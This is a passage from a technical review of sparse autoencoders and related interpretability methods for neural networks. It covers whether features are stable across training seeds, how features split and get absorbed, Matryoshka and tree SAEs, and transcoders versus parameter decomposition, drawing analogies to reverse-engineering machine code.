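Many of these unpaired latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about single characters. In contrast, both SAEs had a latent for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes", with a similarity of 0.97. A researcher who trained only one SAE could not tell from its labels which of these two latents another run would reproduce.

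Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while adding latents or letting more of them be active at once reduced it. The lower overlap in larger dictionaries is a reason to doubt that a large enough one will converge on the true list of features. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than the newer TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common.

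An overlooked shared seed can also make SAEs agree. One study matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, which probably accounts for some of the study's success.

Average similarity can make two training runs look more alike than a count of the features that pass a similarity threshold. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to measure consistency routinely. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs. Every pair might have a similarity of 0.80, or half the pairs might be identical and the other half at 0.60, below the usual threshold.

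Two training runs can learn similar dictionaries but activate different latents on the same text. Nelson and colleagues measured an average dictionary similarity of 0.81 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, but only 40% of the latents active in either SAE on a token were active in both. Each SAE activates 40 latents per token, so the two share about 23. They also proved that for some dictionaries, a different encoder can reconstruct the activations just as accurately while activating different latents.

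### A tie between two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. But even if training always reached the lowest possible loss, different sets of features could tie for it.

Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the activation vectors all have length 1 and are spread evenly around the circle. Each vector lies on or between two neighbouring directions, so adding those two in the right amounts reproduces it exactly. Now suppose all three directions are turned by 60°.

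| Activation vector | Directions at 0°, 120°, 240° | Directions at 60°, 180°, 300° |
|---|---|---|
| at 0° | one latent, strength 1 | two latents, strengths 1 and 1 |
| at 30° | two latents, strengths 1.15 and 0.58 | two latents, strengths 0.58 and 1.15 |
| at 60° | two latents, strengths 1 and 1 | one latent, strength 1 |

The two dictionaries describe the plane equally well and, over the whole circle, use equally many latents at the same total strength, so the loss does not favor either. But each old direction is 60° from the nearest new ones, a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so the two dictionaries count as sharing no features.

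Song and colleagues' score ignores the sign of each similarity, so it would not detect this tie. Turning these directions by 60° gives their exact opposites in a different order, so the score would be a perfect 1. But an ordinary SAE can't use negative strengths, so opposite directions are different latents.

Whether the two dictionaries tie depends on the data. If every activation vector lay at exactly 0°, 120° or 240°, the original dictionary would need one latent for each vector and the turned one would need two. Two seeds can therefore disagree because the activations have no preferred directions in some part of the space, even when nothing went wrong in training.

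### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in a real network. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent in one SAE had a match in about 75% of the other 95, where a match is a latent whose decoder direction has a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable.

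The stable latents contributed much more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than the unstable ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off random sets of each kind. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly harmed the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

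The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Unstable latents seem to respond mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

This makes Paulo and Belrose's result less alarming, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder directions to match, and their dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia dictionaries and an eighth the size of the Llama ones. It is still unclear whether the unshared 70% on Llama is equally unimportant.

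The unstable directions also shared a geometry. They effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accurately described the unstable latents in another run. To show how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently from run to run, much as in the tie above.

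The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this demonstration, because two subspaces that each span three fifths of a space's dimensions overlap considerably by chance, while two random planes in 32 dimensions do not. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but the label scores could still be high. Agreement between seeds is worth reporting because it shows a difference between trained and random networks that Heap and colleagues' label scores did not show.

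### More data

An SAE's reconstruction quality levels off with much less training data than its features need to stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings pair a latent with the same latent in the reference SAE, and "strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

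| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

After 25 million training tokens, the SAEs' reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, and the gap was modest even at 5 million. Anyone judging by reconstruction alone would have stopped training while 83% of the BatchTopK latents still had no strict match.

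The weaker "same partner" test can pair latents that are barely related. In one example, a latent for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions matched a reference latent for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

These percentages don't compare different seeds, for which the figures could be lower. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index (2782 and 1507). That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights, so they probably started from the same weights.

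Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared seeds and found a similar delay. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Longer training does not remove all the disagreement, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8%.

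Ghosh and colleagues also proved a theorem about when more data should help. As the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, under four assumptions:

- Both SAEs have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the true average loss.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
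- Every best solution has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and is clearly separated from any other set of directions.

The last assumption is called identifiability, and whether it holds is most of what a researcher would like to find out. Data spread evenly in a plane violates it, because the original and rotated dictionaries are both optimal. More data can remove the chance effects of a small sample, but the two dictionaries would still score equally well on the objective.

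### Making the runs agree

The easiest way to increase agreement between runs is to choose a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on the same layer of GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
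|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At these sparsity levels, the more stable dictionaries reconstruct the activations less accurately. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise because it has a third as many unstable latents as TopK and nearly the same explained variance.

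*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, this raised the share of strictly matching features among live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But it also killed about 90% of the latents. In the case the paper examines most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of matching features rose only about a tenth as much as their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

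They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text and checking whether the text changes to match the latent's label. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. But only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had usable labels, compared with all 300 from the ordinary one. If the unlabelled latents count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8.0%.

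*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) anchors the dictionary to the data by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of recorded activations. A relaxed version allows small departures. Standard TopK SAEs for the vision model DINOv2 had an average similarity of about 0.5 between seeds. The anchored versions were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, and the relaxed one reconstructed the activations as well as standard SAEs. Part of the standard SAEs' instability may have come from the training procedure, since Nelson and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.84 on DINOv2. Anchoring also wouldn't break the tie in the plane, because averages of the data can point in any direction there.

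When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative strengths, the overlap of active latents on Pythia 160M rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but reconstruction got slightly worse. Adding the five-step encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions improved reconstruction but lowered the overlap to 0.38.

Another approach is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the combined SAE. It explained almost as much variance as a normal SAE and was competitive on a standard benchmark. Some of its latents moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, so those directions apparently help with reconstruction.

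Agreement between runs is not evidence that the features are real if the method would produce that agreement anyway. For example, using the same seed every time would give perfect agreement. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would also agree on every direction, and Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen random decoders do respectably on benchmarks. Liu describes a subtler case, in which a routine for reviving inactive latents briefly raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 before it fell below that of SAEs without the routine. Pooling is less open to this objection than anchoring or a weight penalty, because it selects features that had already reappeared in separate runs.

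Song and colleagues trained SAEs on data generated from 16 known features in 8 dimensions. Similarity between SAEs trained with different seeds rose and fell with their similarity to the true features, which ended at 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. But the SAEs had the right number of latents, and the TopK ones also had the right sparsity, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

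A better test changes something that the training method doesn't control, such as the data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, using two models that turn a whole passage into a single vector. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of the decoder directions matched at the 0.7 threshold. They compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. On the same data, it always finds the same directions, apart from signs, so it would get a perfect score on the seed test. Across collections, at most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%.

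Peng and colleagues interpret this as support for a theory in which activations are sparse sums of "atomic" features. They prove that if the theory holds exactly and the data are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. The theory predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that occur often in both datasets, and the most frequent features were the most likely to match. This makes it hard to believe that the vocabulary is purely arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary is complete, since 41% to 74% of the directions had no match. For now, it seems right to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximation rather than the true list, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, advises.

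### From one model to another

A processor's manual covers every program written for that processor, but a feature dictionary normally belongs to one layer of one model, and another model may have a different number of dimensions. Researchers can still compare two models' latents by checking whether they are active on the same text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to match separately trained SAEs in this way paired only a minority of their latents.

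Ognev and colleagues instead trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. For example, latent 500 has a separate encoder direction and decoder direction in each model, but training encourages it to be active on the same text in all four. Part of the loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs one model's activations from another's latents. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. When the SAE selected 128 active latents for a piece of text separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four.

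Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training produces much of this agreement. Some of it could also arise because all four models receive the same text. A dictionary that mostly recorded which words were present could work for all of them, however each model processed those words. Running the method on networks with random weights would help rule this out.

The dictionary extended to models outside the original four. Ognev and colleagues froze its latents and their labels and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had finished the dictionary. With these, the dictionary reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as an SAE trained for that model alone. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also describes one SAE that serves four model families. For a typical feature among 590 candidates, the inputs that activated it most in different models had an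 overlap of 0.569, about the same as two lists of 50 that share 36 entries.

The latents' labels carried over between models better than their effects did. Ognev and colleagues scored each latent on how well its label described its activity, and these scores correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for the latents' effects on the models' output correlated at only 0.48. Strengthening the same latent usually pushed all the models towards the same subject, but the models partly differed in what they computed with it. By contrast, an x86 instruction to add two registers has the same effect in every program. A shared dictionary could save researchers from labelling every new model from scratch, but they would still have to work out what each model does with the labelled features.

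## Does a larger dictionary reveal more features or divide the old ones?

Some of a larger dictionary's extra latents respond to things that a smaller dictionary missed, while others divide or recombine what the smaller one already covered. Researchers therefore can't use the number of latents to count a network's features, and they have to choose the dictionary's size themselves.

By contrast, the hardware determines which bit strings a processor executes, although analysts can group those strings differently, as the comparison of libLISA with the handmade model showed. The researcher sets an SAE's width, its number of latents, before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this width is distinct from the number of features in the network, which nobody knows.

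Researchers usually try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits them. *ELROND* (2026), which studies image generators, kept its smallest dictionary because one 32 times larger raised the number of latents in use only from 1,497 to 9,228. *Med-SegLens* (2026) tried 8, 16 and 32 times the original width on medical imaging models and kept 16, because the smaller dictionaries had vaguer features and the larger ones had many dead latents. In *How does My Model Fail?* (2025), a search for features related to physical plausibility, increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 16,384 latents raised the number of relevant ones from 170 to 1,896 but lowered their share from 17.2% to 11.6%. The better size depends on whether the researcher wants a short list of features or a long one.

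### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024, *A is for Absorption*) found one latent for tokens starting with "l" and another for tokens starting with "L". They don't consider this much of a problem, since an analyst can easily find both.

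Feature absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to track a general property but is inactive in some cases that have it. A narrower latent is active in those cases instead, and its direction includes the general property.

Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" by perpendicular unit vectors f and g, respectively. Its activation vector is f for "lamp" and f + g for "lion". Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both activation vectors perfectly.

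| Decoder directions | Token | "Starts with L" latent | "Lion" latent | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and g | lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f and g | lion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| f and f + g | lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f and f + g | lion | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show absorption. The encoder switches off the "starts with L" latent on "lion" by using f − g in place of f, because the dot product of f − g and f + g is 1 − 1 = 0. The sparsity penalty increases with total strength, which absorption reduces by 1 on every "lion" without making reconstruction worse. In the many SAEs that keep their decoder directions at length 1, the "lion" latent needs a strength of 1.41 to produce f + g, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

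Absorption can also be partial. Let δ run from 0 for none to 1 for full absorption, and let p be the frequency of "lion" and q the frequency of all other L-words. Chanin and colleagues prove that the average penalty from these two latents is

p(2 − δ) + q,

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof assumes that the narrow feature never occurs without the general one. In simulations where it did so 5% of the time, a weaker form of absorption still appeared. TopK SAEs have no penalty term, but absorption frees one of their k places for another latent, and they show it too.

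Something very similar happens in a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which activates its own latent instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

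To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues prompted it to name the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off had little effect. So the model does represent "short" as starting with S, but anyone relying on the main latent would conclude that it doesn't. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

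### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary width gives a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They call such features canonical units.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, a method called stitching. It uses eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2. If adding a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one reduces the reconstruction error, the narrower SAE was missing information that the latent carries. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already covered that information, and the stitched SAE now adds it twice.

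Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. A latent counted as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This threshold predicted fairly well whether adding the latent to the smaller SAE would help. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were new compared with the 768-latent SAE. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

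The other 879 latents mostly represented the same information as the original 768. Swapping them in usually reduced the number of active latents per token. As a control, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width and found that 94% of latents had a match, so chance differences between runs explain few of the 657 unmatched latents. That control might fail for TopK SAEs or much wider ones, whose latents match less often across seeds.

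Some of the 879 latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they were combinations. The sparsity penalty also rewards combinations. Six latents are enough to represent three colors and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination of color and shape, a blue square activates only one.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents break down into simpler parts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. It broke the direction for "Einstein" down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.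 The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the second one, so a wide dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of the entries in a narrow one.

But the second SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists. The researchers also chose the second SAE's width and sparsity, so they can't treat its latents as indivisible either. The result also doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" out of these parts.

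### How far can splitting go?

Given enough latents, the dictionary that minimizes total latent strength can have one latent for every data point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains this with the same arithmetic that favors absorption. If a data point activates two perpendicular latents at strength 1, their total strength is 2. A single latent pointing at the data point can represent it with a strength of only 1.41.

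Splitting can end sooner, depending on the shape of the data. Points along the same ray from the SAE's offset can share a latent, and points very close to the offset need none. When Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, the SAE used only four of them. More latents therefore stop helping beyond a certain width, which depends partly on the penalty weight λ that the researcher chooses.

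Dorrell also shows that an ideal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is. It must either split "dog" into breeds or turn it into "dog other than a labrador". An SAE for GPT-2 fitted this prediction, with no forbidden pairs among 3,700 latents on the kind of text it was trained on, though some appeared when Dorrell ran it on computer code or French. The lack of such hierarchies in an SAE therefore isn't evidence that the network lacks them. The theory leaves out the limits of a real encoder and applies to the L1 penalty, so other types of SAE may behave differently.

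The weight λ can also determine whether a dictionary is general or specific. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k related concepts present at once, such as several fruits. Each has the shared "fruit" direction plus its own direction of length α. Here the penalty is λ for each active latent. One latent per fruit costs kλ and reconstructs everything, while a single "fruit" latent costs λ plus an error of kα². The general latent is cheaper when

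λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The formula compares only these two options, and a real SAE can mix them. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean a general latent replacing specific ones, which is nearly the reverse of what happens to "lion".

A continuous feature, such as the time of day, may have no natural number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, compare the gain from dividing such a feature more finely with the gain from learning a rarer one. If every feature is either present or absent, each added latent represents the next most common feature. They also simulated a case with one common continuous feature, where finer divisions kept reducing the error slowly. In that simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because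 nearly all its latents represented the continuous one.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When their artificial data points varied in distance from the origin as well as direction, the benefit of extra latents soon levelled off, and real features may be more like these points.

### Hedging and nested dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries have their own problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an SAE has room for "starts with L" but not "lion", it can reduce its average error by mixing a little of "lion" into the "starts with L" direction. In a simulation with a single latent, where a narrow feature accompanied a general one 20% of the time, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the narrow feature as of the general one.

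Hedging can be measured in a language model by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents were hedging, they contained traces of the features that the new latents learn, and they should lose those traces by moving along the new latents' directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the old latents moved this way more than chance would produce at every SAE width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

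Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They trained the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest, and did the same with the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at these four widths and the full width. If a general "starts with L" latent is in the first group and a "lion" latent is in a later one, switching off the general latent on "lion" would now increase the first group's error.

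| With 40 active latents per token | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

This is a large improvement, although explained variance falls by two points and training takes about 50% longer. The latents also seem less like combinations. When Bussmann and colleagues repeated the experiment of training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, the second SAE explained 42% of the variance in those directions for a Matryoshka SAE and 55% for a standard one.

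However, the inner groups are narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between hedging and absorption by changing how much each group counts in the loss, but some of both remained. Results also depend on the number of groups. Three groups gave more absorption than five, while ten gave slightly less than five but harmed the model's predictions and the latents' label scores. On a chess-playing network, where researchers know many of the relevant features in advance, Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features no better than other kinds of SAE.

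Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy in directly in *Tree SAE*. A narrow latent can have a broader parent and is then active only when the parent is, so it can't completely replace the parent. On GPT-2, this limited splitting and absorption about as well as Matryoshka training and gave better reconstructions, but more latents were dead.

Two latents can also be active together without being related. In one of these SAEs, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. A test based only on activity would wrongly treat the time latent as the parent of the party latent. So Cao and colleagues also require both latents' directions to match the narrower concept, but some of the parent-child pairs in their trained SAEs fail this requirement.

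### Is there a correct level of detail?

These results may mean that networks have no correct level of detail for an SAE to find, or that one exists but the training objective keeps SAEs from finding it. Bussmann and colleagues are inclined to blame the objective, because a simple change to it greatly reduced absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that only the reconstruction part of the loss is directly tied to the model's behavior, while the sparsity part is the researchers' assumption about what features are like.

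This explanation is convincing for absorption because the experiment on "short" checks the SAE against outside evidence, the model's own spelling. The "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word.

When a larger dictionary splits a feature, both the broad feature and the narrower ones may be correct. A network could use a "starts with L" feature to spell a word, and separate features for "l" and "L" to decide how to capitalise it. With Matryoshka training, researchers don't have to choose between these levels, because one dictionary keeps several of them. For a continuous feature, any number of divisions may be somewhat arbitrary.

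Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Their experiments can't settle the question because the training objective of the SAEs they used rewards splitting and combining features, whatever the network does. It seems most likely that the objective causes absorption and that many features have more than one useful level of detail.

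Software can also be described at several useful levels. The bytes 48 01 18, which differ from the addition decoded earlier only in the last byte, encode an instruction that adds the contents of rbx to a number in memory. A processor typically carries out this instruction as several micro-operations, which load the number, add to it and store the result. At a higher level, many instructions make up a function, such as one that totals an invoice. An engineer who wants a faster program may count micro-operations, while a malware analyst would rather read functions.

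The processor's design, the instruction manual and the program's source code each define one of these levels exactly. A disassembler can put the start of a function in the wrong place, but the compiler's records would show the mistake. An instruction's micro-operations together produce exactly the same result as the instruction, and a function's instructions produce exactly the same result as the function. By contrast, replacing the 49,152 directions in Leask and colleagues' large dictionary with combinations of 2,304 simpler ones loses almost half of the variance.

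The missing-basis thesis therefore can't be based on the lack of a single correct level, since binaries don't have one either. The important difference is that a binary analyst can move between levels without losing anything.

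## Should the basic units be representations or operations?

A reverse engineer needs both representations and operations, because two networks can represent exactly the same things and use them differently. An SAE dictionary of any size lists only what a network represents. For example, a latent for "plural noun" indicates that the property is present at one point in the network. The machine instruction `add rax, rbx`, by contrast, specifies an operation, including which registers supply the numbers and where the result goes.

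Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out that finding a "Paris feature" in a language model is useful but doesn't explain how the model builds that feature out of simpler ones or what the model then computes from it. Some researchers therefore look for units of computation, either by training a simpler network to imitate a layer or by dividing the network's own weights into parts.

### The same features with different computations

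Suppose two networks both represent a plural noun by (1, 0) and the past tense by (0, 1). In each network, the next layer multiplies these vectors by a matrix. The first network uses the matrix K, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second uses S, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Input | Output of K | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
| plural, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| past tense, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
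| both, (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

K keeps each feature in place and S swaps them. An SAE trained on the layer's input learns the same two latents for both networks. If the two properties are equally common, an SAE trained on the output also finds the same two directions, but with their labels swapped. But a later layer that makes verbs plural when the first coordinate is active works correctly only after K; after S, it makes verbs plural in sentences about the past.

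A researcher who has the weights can easily see what S does by calculating the connection between each input direction and each output direction. This becomes unmanageable with real dictionaries, because two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each have about 268 million such connections. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that SAE training doesn't encourage most of these connections to be zero, and that splitting the latents further adds more connections even if the layer does something very simple.

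A shorter description writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ turns x into (v·x)u, so it reads how far x points along v and writes that much of u. With e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1),

K = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

S = e₂e₁ᵀ + e₁e₂ᵀ.

The first term of S reads from the plural direction and writes to the past-tense direction. This term resembles an instruction much more than a latent does, because it has a source and a destination.

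### Transcoders

A transcoder learns pairs of read and write directions from examples. In its usual form, it approximates a layer's output y by

ŷ = Σ ReLU(v_c·x + b_c) u_c,

where x is the layer's input and each latent c has a read direction v_c, a write direction u_c and an offset b_c. Training reduces the distance between ŷ and y while keeping few latents active. An SAE has almost the same formula, but its target is x itself. A transcoder trained on S could learn exactly the two terms above, so it passes the test that an SAE fails.

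A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and writes a separate vector to each of several layers, so one latent can represent a computation spread over many blocks.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that a transcoder replaces part of the network with a different kind of function. The transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP block it imitates and may use a different activation function, so it can compute things the block could not. It could match the block's outputs by computing them differently, and then its latents would describe the transcoder's computation rather than the network's.

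To test this, they replaced all four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders and measured how far the model's cross-entropy rose above its normal 2.71. In one setting, each transcoder received the activations the original model would have produced. In the other, it received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Perfect copies of the blocks would do equally well in both. The last row of the table gives results for the researchers' own method, which divides the weights.

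| Method | Rise on original activations | Rise on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did well only in the setting they were trained for. They had apparently learned to imitate the blocks and also to compensate for a particular pattern of errors.

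This is good evidence against transcoders trained, like these, on the whole model's output, because that objective rewards one transcoder for cancelling another's errors. It is weaker evidence against ordinary transcoders, which each learn to imitate their own layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained each transcoder with the rest of the model intact, the rise was 0.13 to 0.19 for one replacement and 0.56 to 0.99 for all four. The damage is real, but errors from any imperfect copies would accumulate somewhat.

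### Dividing the weights

Braun and colleagues avoid the replacement network by dividing the original weights. Written out in one long list, a network's weights form a single vector, which they express as a sum of component vectors of the same length. The components have to meet three requirements:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
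- Each is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and matrices of low rank.

For example, a network might use neurons in several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact would make up one component. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

Braun and colleagues describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" rather than as properties of the input. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this definition, "car or cat" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. This is more satisfying than the definitions Elhage and colleagues considered, but much of the difficulty now lies in defining "mechanism". The three requirements define that word, and they can conflict,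 so somebody still has to decide how much each one counts.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, repeats two steps. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the k most influential components and trains them to reproduce the original output. This worked on three toy networks, but it took a lot of tuning, and the researcher had to choose k in advance. It also used a great deal of memory, because every component was as large as the network.

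*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation the approach needs by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. Parts that work together can be grouped into larger components afterwards.

The two methods disagreed about one toy network, which had 50 neurons and had learned to approximate 100 functions of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Both split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. The older method also split the output weights into 100 parts, while the newer one split them into 50 parts that were nearly always needed together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single 50-dimensional operation. They attribute the older result to a badly chosen k. This is plausible, but they were unsure beforehand which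 answer was right, so the experiment doesn't independently confirm the newer method.

### The weights alone do not fix the parts

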